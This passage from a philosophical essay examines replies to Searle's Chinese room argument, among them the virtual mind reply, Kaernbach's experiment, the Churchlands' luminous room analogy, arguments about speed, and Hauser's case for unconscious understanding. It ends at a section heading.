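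The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several later versions. John Haugeland pointed out that Searle is asking what it would be like to consciously carry out operations that, according to the theory, are enough to implement *another* mind. The operator can answer truthfully, but only about what it is like to be the implementer. In 1996, Chalmers called the operator a "demon", a mere facilitator of causes and effects, and suggested that we might regard the room as two mental systems in the same physical space. The organisation that gives rise to the Chinese experiences would be quite distinct from the one that gives rise to the demon's.

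Tim Maudlin's support is more surprising, because he was a critic of strong AI. In 1989 he described Olympia, an imaginary computer made of water and buckets, as part of an argument against the claim that running a program could produce conscious experience. Yet he held that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities" and had not adequately answered the critics who raised the possibility.

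### Cole's Chinese and Korean answers

The philosopher David Cole did the most to develop the reply. He first objects that Searle says too little about the conversation. Searle wants his conclusion to cover programs that could pass the hardest Turing test, and people who talk for long do not stick to stories about restaurants. Cole therefore adds questions such as "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?"

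Suppose the operator is a tall Californian who had toast for breakfast. The Chinese answers describe a short woman in Chengdu who had rice porridge and has complicated feelings about Mao. None of this is true of the operator, and he did not make it up. His memories, beliefs and tastes play no part in producing the answers, although his hard work does. If he had been a short Texan who skipped breakfast, the same rules would have produced answers describing the same woman. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, it belongs to someone other than the operator.

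In 1991 he added a second language. The operator now runs one large program that answers questions in Chinese and also in Korean. The Korean answers describe a retired fisherman, say, who remembers nothing of Chengdu. Each answerer denies knowing the other's language. Let *c* be whoever understands the Chinese questions, *k* whoever understands the Korean ones, and *o* the operator. Cole's argument then runs roughly as follows:

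1. *c* understands Chinese and no Korean, while *k* understands Korean and no Chinese.
2. One mind cannot both understand Korean and understand no Korean, so *c* and *k* are different minds.
3. If *o* were the same mind as *c* and also the same mind as *k*, then *c* and *k* would be one mind.
4. Therefore *o* is not both of them.

It is sensible to conclude that the operator is neither the woman nor the fisherman, though the argument so far does not strictly prove it. He runs both sets of rules in the same way, so identifying him with one rather than the other would be arbitrary, and neither of them shares his memories. Cole makes the same argument about the system made up of the operator and the whole program, which is related to both answerers in the same way. He infers that minds and persons are generally more abstract than the physical things that realise them.

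Defenders of the systems reply can count two systems, one made up of the operator and the Chinese part of the program and the other of the operator and the Korean part, just as two firms can share an accountant. Each answerer could then be one of these systems. If so, the two replies differ mainly in how to count, and on both of them the operator is not the one who understands.

The greater weakness is in the first step, which assumes that *c* and *k* exist. A novelist can write letters from two characters who share no memories and can't read each other's language, and nobody concludes that the characters are two more people. Unlike the operator, the novelist understands the letters. But people who understood Chinese and Korean presumably wrote the program, and a sceptic can trace the two personalities back to them.

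Harnad (1990), in *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors*, gives a general form of this worry. People project an interpretation onto something, such as tea leaves or a dream, and when asked to justify it, they offer more of the same interpretation as evidence. Someone who takes the answer about porridge as a sign of a woman who remembers her breakfast may be doing the same, though the comparison isn't quite fair. Tea leaves don't answer follow-up questions, whereas the woman from Chengdu will give a consistent account of her breakfast for as long as anyone asks, so the pattern is in the answers and not only in the reader's interpretation. Searle and the functionalists disagreed from the start about whether such a pattern amounts to a mind. Cole has shown that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it isn't the operator.

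### Two minds in one head

Cole and Block both compare the operator who memorises the program to someone with multiple personality, a condition in which a person seems to have distinct personalities and one may report no memory of what another has done. The English speaker and the Chinese speaker would be two people in the same head. Dennett, quoted by Damper, raises the further possibility that the English speaker might have been "engulfed within another person" who understands Chinese. Dennett regards this line of objection as a definitive refutation of Searle, but Damper is less sure. He thinks Searle's reply does not obviously meet the main criticism, but also that Dennett has never made it clear enough which objection is supposed to be fatal.

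Multiple personality is weak evidence for a second mind, since clinicians disagree about how distinct the personalities are. Split-brain patients offer better evidence. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested people whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech. When a picture appeared only on the left side of a patient's view, so that it reached only the right half of the brain, the patient typically reported seeing nothing. But the patient could still pick out the matching object by touch from behind a screen, using the left hand, which the right half controls. Some patients could do this even when the experimenters showed the object's written name instead of a picture.

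This looks like the case that Searle's critics needed, because the patient sincerely denies having seen a word that something in the patient's head has apparently read and understood. Perhaps the whole patient understood the word and only the talking half was unaware of it, so no part understood anything the person didn't. But then the patient's spoken denial was mistaken, and Searle relies on a spoken denial. Either way, the fact that someone says he doesn't understand doesn't safely show that nothing in him understands. Researchers still dispute whether these patients, who generally behave like one person in daily life, have two minds.

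Searle could accept all of this. Both halves of a split brain are brain tissue, which in his view has the causal powers that understanding requires, so a second mind there would not show that a program could produce one. The talking half also doesn't carry out the other half's work, whereas the operator deliberately performs every step of the Chinese conversation. The split-brain cases make step 3 of Searle's answer harder to defend, but they don't support the claim that the memorised program understands.

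### Harnad's check from inside

Harnad has the most interesting argument on Searle's side. Ordinarily we can't become another thing to check whether it has a mind. But according to strong AI, having a mind is a matter of running the right program, and computation is *implementation-independent*. Harnad (2012) writes in *Minds, Brains and Turing* that if computation can really do something, it can do the same thing in any physical implementation. Anyone who can run the program can therefore check the theory from inside. If the theory is right, that person should have the mental states that the program is supposed to produce.

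Searle runs the program and finds no understanding of Chinese, so Harnad concludes that no computer running the same program understands Chinese either. Harnad imagines the conversation continuing by email for a lifetime. If a Chinese pen pal asked whether Searle understood Chinese, the reply, in Chinese, would be that the question was absurd after forty years of correspondence. If someone asked him in English, he would truthfully say that he couldn't understand a word. Harnad says that Searle lacks the feeling of understanding Chinese, and that only Searle can know whether he has it.

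Harnad is right that implementation doesn't matter if strong AI is true. Any understanding the program produces in a computer must therefore also be produced when Searle runs it, but this doesn't imply that Searle himself has that understanding. A new laptop can run an emulator, a program that imitates an old games console step by step. If the imitation console crashes, the laptop needn't crash, even though it carries out every operation that the crash consists of. Implementation-independence guarantees that the crash will happen on any machine that runs the emulator in the same way, but not that the machine itself will crash.

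Harnad's appeal to feeling also limits what Searle can report. If only Searle can know whether he has the feeling of understanding Chinese, because the feeling would be his, then only a second mind could know whether it had that feeling. Searle cannot report that the feeling is absent in that mind. When the pen pal asks, the reply is that the question is absurd. Harnad gives that reply no weight, and he may be right, but his conclusion then no longer rests on checking from inside.

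The blogger Zinbiel, in *Searle's Inside Man*, makes a similar point by fitting the original room with two slots, one for English and one for Chinese. We post a Chinese story about burgers, and the room produces sensible replies about it. We then post a question in English, asking whether the operator knows what the discussion was about. He writes that he doesn't, and everything that leads to this answer happens inside his own skull until he picks up a pencil. When we post the same question in Chinese, it goes through the rules, and the answer is "Of course I know." The verdict that the room understands nothing thus comes from a process that doesn't involve the room's program. Zinbiel attributes this to one-way dependence, since the room relies entirely on the operator, who doesn't rely on it at all.

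Searle's memorised room has no slots, but the operator still answers English and Chinese questions by different routes. When someone asks him in English whether he understands Chinese, he answers without using the memorised rules, which would lead him to say yes.

Harnad's remaining complaint is that the second mind is an *ad hoc* speculation that people would not believe if they had no theory to save. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, which Damper quotes, he says that such speculations show only that Searle's argument is not a proof. Damper remarks that Searle's opponents would gladly agree. The charge is also not entirely fair, because functionalists already held that a mind exists wherever the right organisation does, including inside somebody's head. They did not have to add anything to their theory when Searle imagined memorising the program. But Harnad is right that they were drawing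 a consequence from their theory and that nobody had observed a second mind. People memorise long sets of rules for card games and long division, and nobody has yet reported that this produced a second mind.

### Penrose and the understanding that leaves no trace

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds the second mind too implausible to take seriously. In a 2002 article described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expands the room to the size of India and has its inhabitants do the processing. He rejects the idea that "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" goes along with carrying out the program but does not impinge at all on the consciousness of whoever carries it out. This objection doesn't depend on his separate argument, based on Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems, that computation can't account for consciousness.

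Defenders of the virtual mind reply think that the understanding has a body, namely the people of India and their paperwork, or the operator's brain, so "disembodied" is the wrong word for it. A computer program needs something to run on, and so would a mind that a program produces.

The rest of the objection is harder to assess. In the Indian version, a clerk in Jaipur who adds two numbers is in the same position as a student in Dneprov's stadium, so it would be odd if the understanding impinged on anyone. Many readers will still find it incredible that the population as a whole understands anything, but they are judging the population directly, as Block's readers do.

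Penrose has a better case with the memorised room than with India, because every step passes through one person's consciousness. It is hard to see how someone could consciously perform every operation that makes up a thought about porridge and never get a hint of porridge. This is probably because the steps are too small and too many. Each instruction concerns the shape of a symbol, and by the time the operator has carried out the millionth, he has forgotten nearly all the others. Zinbiel compares him to someone trying to review a film after seeing it one pixel at a time, who has in a sense seen everything in the film but can't tell whether it was a western.

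This shows that a second mind could escape the operator's notice. Penrose can reply that the film exists whether or not the viewer can follow it, and that we know this because we can watch it at normal speed. Nobody can do the same with the memorised program. The closest equivalent is reading its answers in Chinese, which he and Searle don't accept as evidence of understanding.

### Kaernbach's experiment

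In 2005 the psychologist Christian Kaernbach tried to test the virtual mind reply in the laboratory. His participants could not memorise a program for Chinese, so he gave them the rules of a finite algebraic field, a finite set whose elements can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided (except by zero) under the usual laws of arithmetic, always giving another element of the set. One of the simplest fields has five elements, the numbers 0 to 4, which start again after 4 like the hours on a clock, so 2 + 4 = 1 and 2 × 4 = 3.

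Kaernbach disguised the numbers as letters. In the field of five, for example, H, R, B, L and W could stand for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two sums above would then become the rules that B and W give R under one operation and L under the other. Someone could learn the whole table of such rules without suspecting that it had anything to do with numbers, just as the operator learns rules for Chinese characters. Kaernbach's participants first worked from a table and eventually memorised the rules, so they went through both of Searle's versions, with the book and without it.

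The participants mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of what the letters meant, as Searle would have predicted. But a defender of virtual minds would predict this too, since on that view the participant is not the one who understands. Kaernbach therefore looked for understanding that the participants could not report, by timing them on each problem and comparing the pattern with that of a control group who knew about the arithmetic. If something in the uninformed participants was tacitly treating the letters as numbers, they might be quick and slow on the same problems as the informed group.

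The two patterns were quite similar, but Kaernbach could explain the correlation by memory load (how much a person has to keep in mind to solve a problem) and response priming (a head start that one answer gets from what came just before). Both are effects of handling the symbols, and neither requires knowing what they mean. In the field of five, for example, H stands for zero, so adding H to any letter leaves the letter unchanged. Someone who knows the arithmetic will find those problems easy, but so will someone who has only noticed that adding H never changes anything. Kaernbach found no trace of tacit knowledge of the meaning in the uninformed group.

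The result counts against the idea that memorising rules, at least rules this simple, tends to give a person some grasp of what they mean, even one the person cannot report. The way children pick up arithmetic might have led one to expect such a grasp.

It is much weaker evidence against a second mind. Defenders of the virtual mind reply meant a program that could converse for forty years on subjects as different as breakfast and Mao. They never claimed that a mind would arise from something as small as the table for adding in the field of five, which has only twenty-five entries, so they could expect a negative result here as confidently as Searle could.

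A further difficulty is that Kaernbach was looking for effects on reaction times that the handling of symbols could not explain. Believers in virtual minds think that understanding consists in handling symbols in a sufficiently complex and well-organised way, not in something extra that would speed up the answers. If they are right, a complete account of the symbol handling would also explain every reaction time, even in an operator whose program did produce a mind. An experiment of this design would then give the same result whether or not there was a second mind.

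Algebra is also an odd choice for testing whether someone has got from syntax to semantics. Chinese words get much of their meaning from referring to things outside the language, such as hamburgers, whereas the elements of a finite field don't refer to anything outside the field. Mathematicians treat two fields as the same for algebraic purposes if their tables match, whatever the elements are called, so a participant who had mastered the tables had already learned all the structure there was. The informed group also knew that the letters stood for numbers, which they had presumably used since childhood to count things.

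## The luminous room: a property present but too weak to notice

Kaernbach looked for hidden understanding and did not find it, but a failed search counts against a theory only if the theory implies that the search should have succeeded. Paul and Patricia Churchland made much the same point in *Could a Machine Think?* (*Scientific American*, January 1990), where they compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Searle replied in the same issue, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects and symbols, as such, have none.

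### Two arguments with one form

The Churchlands set their story shortly after 1864, when few people yet appreciated the evidence for the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's suggestion that light and electromagnetic waves are the same thing. A sceptic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves and should light the room, yet the room stays dark. The sceptic finds it inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

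Each line of the sceptic's argument matches a line of Searle's:

| | Searle's argument | The sceptic's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Computer programs are formal (syntactic). | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Axiom 2 | Human minds have mental contents (semantics). | The essential property of light is luminance. |
| Axiom 3 | Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. | Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. |
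| Conclusion | Programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. | Electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it. |

The sceptic's conclusion is false, and the Churchlands blame the third axiom. The sceptic believed that axiom because the room looked dark, much as Searle's readers believe his third axiom because the Chinese room seems to contain no understanding. The parody therefore challenges Searle's third axiom rather than the form of his argument. It shows that a vivid example can make an axiom of this kind seem obvious even when it is false.

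The Churchlands add two real cases. The philosopher George Berkeley found it unintelligible that sound could be compression waves in the air, and well into the twentieth century some people could not imagine that lifeless matter, however organised, could be alive.

In the story, Maxwell first answers that the man moves the magnet far too slowly. The sceptic replies that frequency is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything essential to light according to Maxwell's theory. Maxwell then insists that the room is full of light that is too weak for anyone to see. The Churchlands think that he would be right and that people in the 1860s would have laughed at him.

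### What is in the dark room

The wavelength of an electromagnetic wave is the speed of light divided by the frequency. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so if the man pumps the magnet three times a second, the wavelength is about 100,000 kilometres, or two and a half times the distance round the Earth. Visible light has wavelengths of roughly 400 to 750 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and oscillates between 400 and 750 trillion times a second. Green light, near the middle of that range, oscillates nearly 200 trillion times as fast as the man's hand. The Churchlands put the shortfall at a factor of 10¹⁵, which corresponds to pumping the magnet about once every two seconds.

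A stronger magnet wouldn't make the waves visible. Electromagnetic waves deliver energy in packets, each with an energy proportional to the wave's frequency. A pigment molecule in the eye responds only to a packet with about as much energy as one of visible light. At three oscillations a second, each packet has less than a hundred-trillionth of that much energy.

Whether there is light in the room depends partly on what "light" means. Some physicists use the word for electromagnetic radiation of any frequency, and in that sense there is a little. There is less than the story suggests, because within thousands of kilometres of such a slow source, most of the changing field stays around the magnet and does not travel away as a wave. If "light" means what people see by, there is none. The Churchlands' term "luminance" is awkward, since lighting engineers define it by the sensitivity of the human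 eye, which is zero at this frequency. The sceptic is therefore right that the room is dark, but this does not count against Maxwell, whose theory never implied that a man could make visible light by hand.

This leaves two ways to apply the story to the Chinese room. Perhaps the room understands Chinese but nobody notices. Or perhaps it understands nothing, but the same sort of activity would amount to understanding if it were faster or better organised. A defender of strong AI, as Searle defines it, can accept only the first, because on that view anything that runs the right program understands.

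The magnet's field is also easy to detect with instruments, even though the man can't see it. A compass on the table would twitch with every stroke, and a coil of wire connected to a sensitive voltmeter would show a voltage rising and falling in time with his arm. There is no agreed equivalent of these instruments for detecting understanding.

### Searle's reply

Searle objects that an argument from analogy works only if the two cases are alike, and he thinks these are not. The electromagnetic explanation of light is "a causal story right down to the ground", but the symbols 0 and 1 have no physical powers of their own, since almost anything can serve as either. As symbols, they can only bring about the next step when the program runs. Much about electromagnetism was still unknown in Maxwell's day, but Searle thinks we already know everything relevant about 0s and 1s, so it makes no sense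 to wait for further research.

Searle then supposes that some undetectable Chinese thinking really is going on in the room, and asks what would make it *Chinese* thinking. The operator might treat the symbols as chess moves, and a woman looking in through the window might read them as predictions about the stock market. Searle holds that there is no limit to the number of such interpretations, and that the symbols have no meaning of their own that would make one of them correct.

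To read a long Chinese conversation as chess, the operator would need a code that turned every exchange into legal moves in a sensible order, and the code would supply most of the chess. Some ambiguity would still remain. Suber (1989), in *Mind and Baud Rate*, accepts this because he takes the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in logic, to show that syntax alone cannot fix a single interpretation. He concludes that some large ambiguities are inevitable, but denies that they prevent meaning from arising out of syntax. Searle would find that hard to accept, because when he thinks about a hamburger, his thought does not seem ambiguous.

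Searle's reply ends with a dilemma for the Churchlands. They might mean syntax in the abstract, in which case it has no physical powers and is nothing like electromagnetism. Or they might mean the hardware that runs the program, which does have physical powers. Searle's own computers gave off heat and a humming noise. He allows that a computer could, as a matter of logic, give off consciousness too, though he thinks this is scientifically out of the question. But defenders of strong AI can't appeal to the hardware, because they hold that the kind of hardware doesn't matter.

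Searle also accuses the Churchlands of misdescribing strong AI. He says its defenders claim that a computer with the right program *must* think, because there is nothing more to thinking than running the program, not that it *might* have some mental property nobody has detected yet.

That is a fair account of strong AI, but it doesn't defeat the analogy. If light is electromagnetic radiation within a certain range of frequencies, anything that gives off such radiation must give off light. A single source that gave off the radiation without light would refute the theory, but the man with the magnet is not such a source. Likewise, a single room that ran the right program without understanding anything would refute strong AI, but someone would first have to establish that the room understood nothing.

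### Recipes and crumbly cakes

Several critics think that Searle's dilemma leaves out a third possibility. A program is abstract, but a running program is a physical process, and it may have its powers because of how it is organised, whatever it is made of. Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), makes the point with another parody of Searle's axioms:

1. A recipe is purely syntactic.
2. Syntax alone is not enough to make anything crumbly.
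3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore, following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

Chalmers thinks that a program specifies a class of physical systems, just as a recipe specifies a class of cakes. The cakes are crumbly even though the recipe is not. He agrees that no program has a mind, but he attributes mental properties to the systems that run it, which have "causal heft".

Dennett (1987) had already remarked in *Fast Thinking* that a program lying on a shelf can't even add 2 and 2. He assumes, correctly, that Searle knows this. Searle explicitly says that even *running* a program is not enough for a mind. The recipe parody therefore matters only if running a program adds something that could be relevant to understanding.

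Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) sets out what a physical object needs to run a program. It must have enough distinguishable states and be able to read and alter its memory. Its structure must also ensure that it *would* have responded correctly to inputs it never in fact receives. A film of an adding machine goes through the same sequence of positions as the machine did, but it would show the same answer whatever numbers someone typed in, so it isn't adding. Whether an object runs a given program is thus largely a matter of how its parts depend on one another, and beer cans and string could satisfy the conditions as well as silicon could.

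The Chinese room satisfies them too. What the operator writes on one slip of paper depends on what is on the others, and Chalmers argues that the slips therefore form a physical system whose parts affect one another through the operator, rather than just a pile of symbols. This avoids both sides of Searle's dilemma, because the slips have real effects and it doesn't matter that they are made of paper.

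As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the voltages in a computer count as 0s and 1s only because someone interprets them that way. But that interpretation doesn't determine whether a change in one voltage leads to a change in another, and Maudlin's conditions depend largely on facts of that kind.

The cake is not an ideal example for Chalmers, however, because a cake owes its crumbliness to flour and butter. If a child follows every step of the recipe with wet sand, the result is not a cake. A recipe lists ingredients but a program does not, so Searle can say that understanding is like crumbliness, and that a computer goes through the steps with the wrong stuff. Harnad presses a similar objection against Chalmers in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), where he compares a computer model of the mind to a computer model of a furnace, which lacks a furnace's essential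 causal property. More recently, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) restates Searle's distinction between simulating a process and instantiating it, and agrees that the causal powers of the physical material are what matter.

Chalmers accepts that a simulated hurricane gets no one wet. He proposes that a simulation of something is the real thing only when being that thing depends solely on functional organisation. He calls such a property an *organisational invariant*. Having a causal loop is one, because any simulation of a system with a causal loop also contains one, but being a hurricane is not, because it requires fast-moving air. The question is whether understanding is an organisational invariant. The recipe parody can't settle this, and Chalmers relies on a separate argument in which artificial parts replace neurons one at a time. Searle was probably right that a symbol can only bring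 about the next step, but a functionalist will say that understanding requires only enough such steps, properly organised.

### Whether speed matters

The man with the magnet moves it too slowly to make visible light, and the operator is slow too. Dennett cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At one operation a second, the operator would need about 32 million years to perform as many operations as the brain does in one second.

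The psychologist Steven Pinker endorsed the luminous room argument in 1997 and applied it to speed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks Searle's room seems to understand nothing because Searle slows computation until we no longer think of it as understanding, just as the sceptic slows electromagnetic waves until we no longer see them as light. Suber had already suspected in 1989 that slowness alone gives Searle's conclusion much of its appeal. He said that if speed is irrelevant to mind, Searle misleads his readers by changing it.

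Pinker's comparison is less exact than it seems. An electromagnetic wave slowed to three oscillations a second is invisible, and it also can't drive photosynthesis or fade a curtain. A slowed program, however, still gives the same answers in the same order. Slowness also doesn't explain why the operator, when asked in English, says he knows no Chinese, since he would say the same if he worked a million times faster. At most, slowness might explain why people outside find it hard to believe that the room as a whole understands.

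Suber also considers whether a slow system would lack something that a fast one has, and gives examples on both sides. A slow computer and a fast one can run the same software and do the same work, but a balloon shrinks if cooling slows the air molecules inside it. He then imagines a knob that slows every process in a brain. As someone turns it down, the mind might stop abruptly at some point or fade gradually. In a note added in 2000, he suggests that it might instead stay just as sharp and only become slower.

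Dennett holds that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to act is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He imagines two systems that run the same program, one about a million times slower, so that it takes eleven and a half days to do what the other does in a second. Dennett thinks we might call only the fast one a mind, because only it could guide a body through the world.

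Dennett thinks speed matters relative to the surroundings, and he doesn't believe in a critical speed at which a mind appears. If everything important in the world happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. This weakens the case against the Chinese room, which has no body to steer through traffic. If the people outside were willing to wait, the room's slowness would not obviously matter, even by Dennett's standard.

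Maudlin disagrees with Dennett about slowness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that even extreme slowness does not rule out thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that meeting extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would show nothing about whether we understand our own languages. That seems right, since someone who takes a week to work through a page of German may understand it as well as someone who takes a minute. The two are partly talking about different things, since Dennett is concerned with coping in the world and Maudlin with thought and experience.

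Maudlin also distrusts his own reaction to strange machinery. He may feel that windmills and beer cans could never be conscious, but he can think of no reason to give that feeling any weight. He can't understand how water pulsing through pipes could give rise to a toothache, but he can't understand how impulses in neurons do either.

### Maxwell's theory and theories of understanding

Maxwell had better reason to believe in invisible light than anyone has to believe in undetected understanding. He had calculated from electrical measurements that electromagnetic waves travel at about 310,000 kilometres a second, within a few per cent of the measured speed of light. In the late 1880s, Heinrich Hertz used electric sparks to produce invisible waves several metres long and showed that they reflect, refract and polarise as light does. Physicists accepted that visible light is also an electromagnetic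 wave because it shared so many independently measurable properties with these waves.

The Churchlands recommend that defenders of AI respond similarly, by saying that Searle has not established his third axiom, that the Chinese room proves nothing either way, and that the question needs research. This is good advice, but the research would have to find properties that both sides accept as signs of understanding, and then check whether symbol handling produces them. Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's and says this isn't enough for understanding. Functionalism would do for understanding what Maxwell's theory did for light if it were as well supported, but philosophers disagree about it partly because they disagree about cases like the Chinese room.

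The analogy therefore shows that failing to notice any understanding doesn't prove there is none, but it gives no reason to think that understanding is present.

Dennett makes a similar complaint about Searle, who allows that a device made of silicon chips might match a brain's behaviour exactly and still have no intentionality. Searle says that whether chips could produce intentionality is an empirical question, and Dennett asks what evidence could settle it. If surgeons opened your head and found chips, you would know that chips can produce intentionality, but nobody else would. For all anyone else can tell, the brains of left-handed people might only mimic it, and asking them would be pointless, since they would give the same answers either way. So Searle, too, believes in a property that outsiders might be unable to detect by any test. He would reply that it is not hidden from the subject,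 who knows what "hamburger" means. This answers the charge that understanding is hidden from everyone, but it gives an outsider nothing to measure.

### The wrong kind of system

The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. They thought well of the systems reply only because its defenders refused to accept his third axiom. They also rejected the Turing test as sufficient proof of a mind, because they thought it mattered how a system arrives at its answers.

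The Churchlands doubted rule-based programs because of how they performed. By the late 1970s, simulations of tasks like recognising objects were taking far longer than a real visual system does, although signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. They were also bad at finding the relevant facts in a large store of knowledge, and got worse as the store grew. The Churchlands concluded that step-by-step symbol handling was the wrong design. They preferred connectionist networks, whose units work in parallel, as neurons do, and which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. Such a network can keep working after losing some connections, and handling symbols by rules is at most one of the skills it might learn.

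Paul and Patricia Churchland did not think Searle's argument applied to parallel networks. They calculated that his imagined gym would need at least 10¹⁴ people to simulate a brain, the combined population of more than 10,000 Earths. If someone assembled such a crowd and copied every connection faithfully, they thought the natural assumption would be that it could think.

Searle answered that a serial machine, which does one thing at a time, can carry out any computation that a parallel machine can. He was right, and this creates a difficulty for the Churchlands. One man with a long enough rule book could simulate their network unit by unit. If his simulation would understand Chinese, some Chinese room understands Chinese. Otherwise, running a program is not enough for understanding, which is what Searle set out to prove.

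## Whether someone can understand without being aware of it

Defenders of the systems reply and the virtual mind reply accept the operator's word that he knows no Chinese, and they attribute the understanding to something other than him. A bolder reply is that he understands Chinese himself without knowing it. There would then be no need to look for a second mind in his head. But this reply has to overcome first-person authority, the presumption that people are right about their own mental states.

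People can apparently know things without realising it. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described Jean, a French Canadian who insists that he has never learned any English history. When a friend quizzes him, Jean correctly says that Elizabeth I died in 1603, though he thinks he is guessing. He once had to learn such dates but has forgotten doing so. Radford concluded that Jean had known the date all along, although many philosophers disagree. Jean's case differs from that of the operator in the Chinese room, who was never taught Chinese.

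### Hauser's argument

Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, suggests that the operator might understand Chinese unconsciously. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone knows no Chinese, two kinds of evidence normally agree. The person finds no understanding by introspection, and other people find none in what the person says and does.
2. In the Chinese room the two kinds of evidence conflict, because the operator finds no understanding but the people outside receive excellent answers.
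3. Searle concludes that the operator does not understand, so he lets introspection override the answers.
4. Functionalists do not give introspection that privilege, and neither do behaviourists, who define mental states by how people behave.
5. An experiment that is supposed to decide between theories must not assume something that one of them denies.
6. Therefore the Chinese room does not refute functionalism.

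Hauser needs to show only that the operator's failure to notice any understanding of Chinese doesn't settle whether he understands it. In a later paper, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hauser accuses Searle of a Cartesian bias. Descartes could clearly imagine existing without his body, and wrongly inferred that he could exist without it. Hauser thinks Searle makes a similar mistake when he infers that he understands nothing from the fact that this seems obvious to him.

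Searle could answer that believing a man who says he doesn't speak Chinese is not especially Cartesian. Functionalists believe such people too, but they can explain why the reports are normally reliable, since a person's understanding of a language is normally among the causes of what the person says about it. In the memorised room, the rules that produce the Chinese answers have no influence on what the operator says in English, so the usual reliability of such reports is no reason to trust the operator's denial.

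Hauser also cites the Wrens (members of the Women's Royal Naval Service), who deciphered German naval messages during the Second World War by following procedures Turing had devised, without knowing what the work was for. Turing conjectured that they were doing something intellectual without being aware of it. Hauser adds that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, recorded people's running commentaries as they carried out logical deductions without knowing what the symbols meant, and treated the deductions as real.

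These examples show that people can perform an intellectual task without knowing what it is. But a Wren who knew no German could decipher a message perfectly and still have no idea what it said. Deciphering is like playing chess in this respect, so Searle can accept that someone may decipher a message without being aware of it and still deny that understanding can happen that way.

Hauser also doubts that anyone could follow so complicated a program fast enough on paper, or accurately enough in the head, to hold a conversation. He suspects that anyone who did manage it would become aware of what the symbols meant. He may be right, but that wouldn't help a defender of *unconscious* understanding, because the operator would then understand Chinese in the ordinary way.

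### Searle's first-person view

Searle advised students of the mind to "always insist on the first-person point of view". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defended this by claiming that the mind has a first-person ontology. A pain, unlike a mountain, exists only if somebody experiences it. Searle extended this to the mind as a whole, which he said consists of subjective experiences "right down to the ground". He denied that this made him a dualist, because he held that the brain causes these experiences and that they occur in the brain.

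Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, calls this position highly idiosyncratic, because it places a "subjective ontology" alongside the objective world that science describes. But the position is about what mental states are, and it doesn't imply that people are always right about their own. In 1990 Searle explicitly denied that people's knowledge of their own conscious states has any special privilege. He thought this knowledge was rather imperfect and that, strictly speaking, there was no such thing as introspection.

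This partly answers Hauser, who accuses Searle of relying on privileged access, but it also weakens the operator's report. If people know their own minds imperfectly, Searle has to explain why the operator couldn't be wrong about Chinese. He could say that people make small mistakes about their conscious states but would not overlook fluent conscious understanding of a whole language. That is plausible, but it rules out only conscious understanding, and Hauser suggested that the operator might understand Chinese unconsciously.

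Searle sometimes didn't rely on the operator's report at all. In a 1988 passage that Hauser quotes, he said the point of the story was to remind us that handling symbols differs from knowing what they mean, not to appeal to an intuition that he doesn't understand Chinese. If so, the operator's ignorance only illustrates the point and isn't independent evidence for it.

He had another argument against unconscious understanding, which he called the *Connection Principle*. It says that an unconscious state is genuinely about something only if it is the sort of state that could, at least in principle, become conscious. His reasoning went roughly like this:

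1. Every thought represents its object under some aspect. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, for example, although they are the same stuff.
2. Facts about neurons or behaviour do not by themselves determine which aspect a thought involves.
3. While a thought is unconscious, nothing is going on except the activity of neurons.
4. Therefore an unconscious thought can have an aspect only because those neurons are able to produce a conscious thought that has it.

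A sleeping woman can still believe that Paris is in France, because she could wake up and think so. The operator has no comparable ability to think consciously in Chinese about hamburgers. If the principle is true, Searle has a reason to deny that the operator understands even unconsciously, one that doesn't depend on the operator's opinion of himself.

However, Searle also accepted that some people could have a desire for water that can never become conscious because something in their brains blocks it. He thought they still have the desire because they are in the same brain state that produces a conscious desire for water in everyone else. Block saw that this concession could threaten Searle's position. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". They seem to follow a rule about words formed from verbs, because if you tell them that "to bling" means to look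 under tables, they will call someone who does it a "blinger" with no hard "g". Hardly any of them are conscious of the rule.

Block then imagines people who are conscious of the rule, and whose brains are otherwise in the same state as ours when they use it. By Searle's reasoning about the blocked desire, only a blockage would keep us from being conscious of the rule, so it would be accessible to our consciousness in principle. But Searle wanted to exclude such rules from the mind. Someone who thinks the operator unconsciously understands Chinese can likewise imagine an operator who is aware of what the symbols mean while running the program. Searle would need a stricter sense of "in principle" that rules out the operator's understanding but keeps the blocked desire.

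### Whether understanding has a feeling

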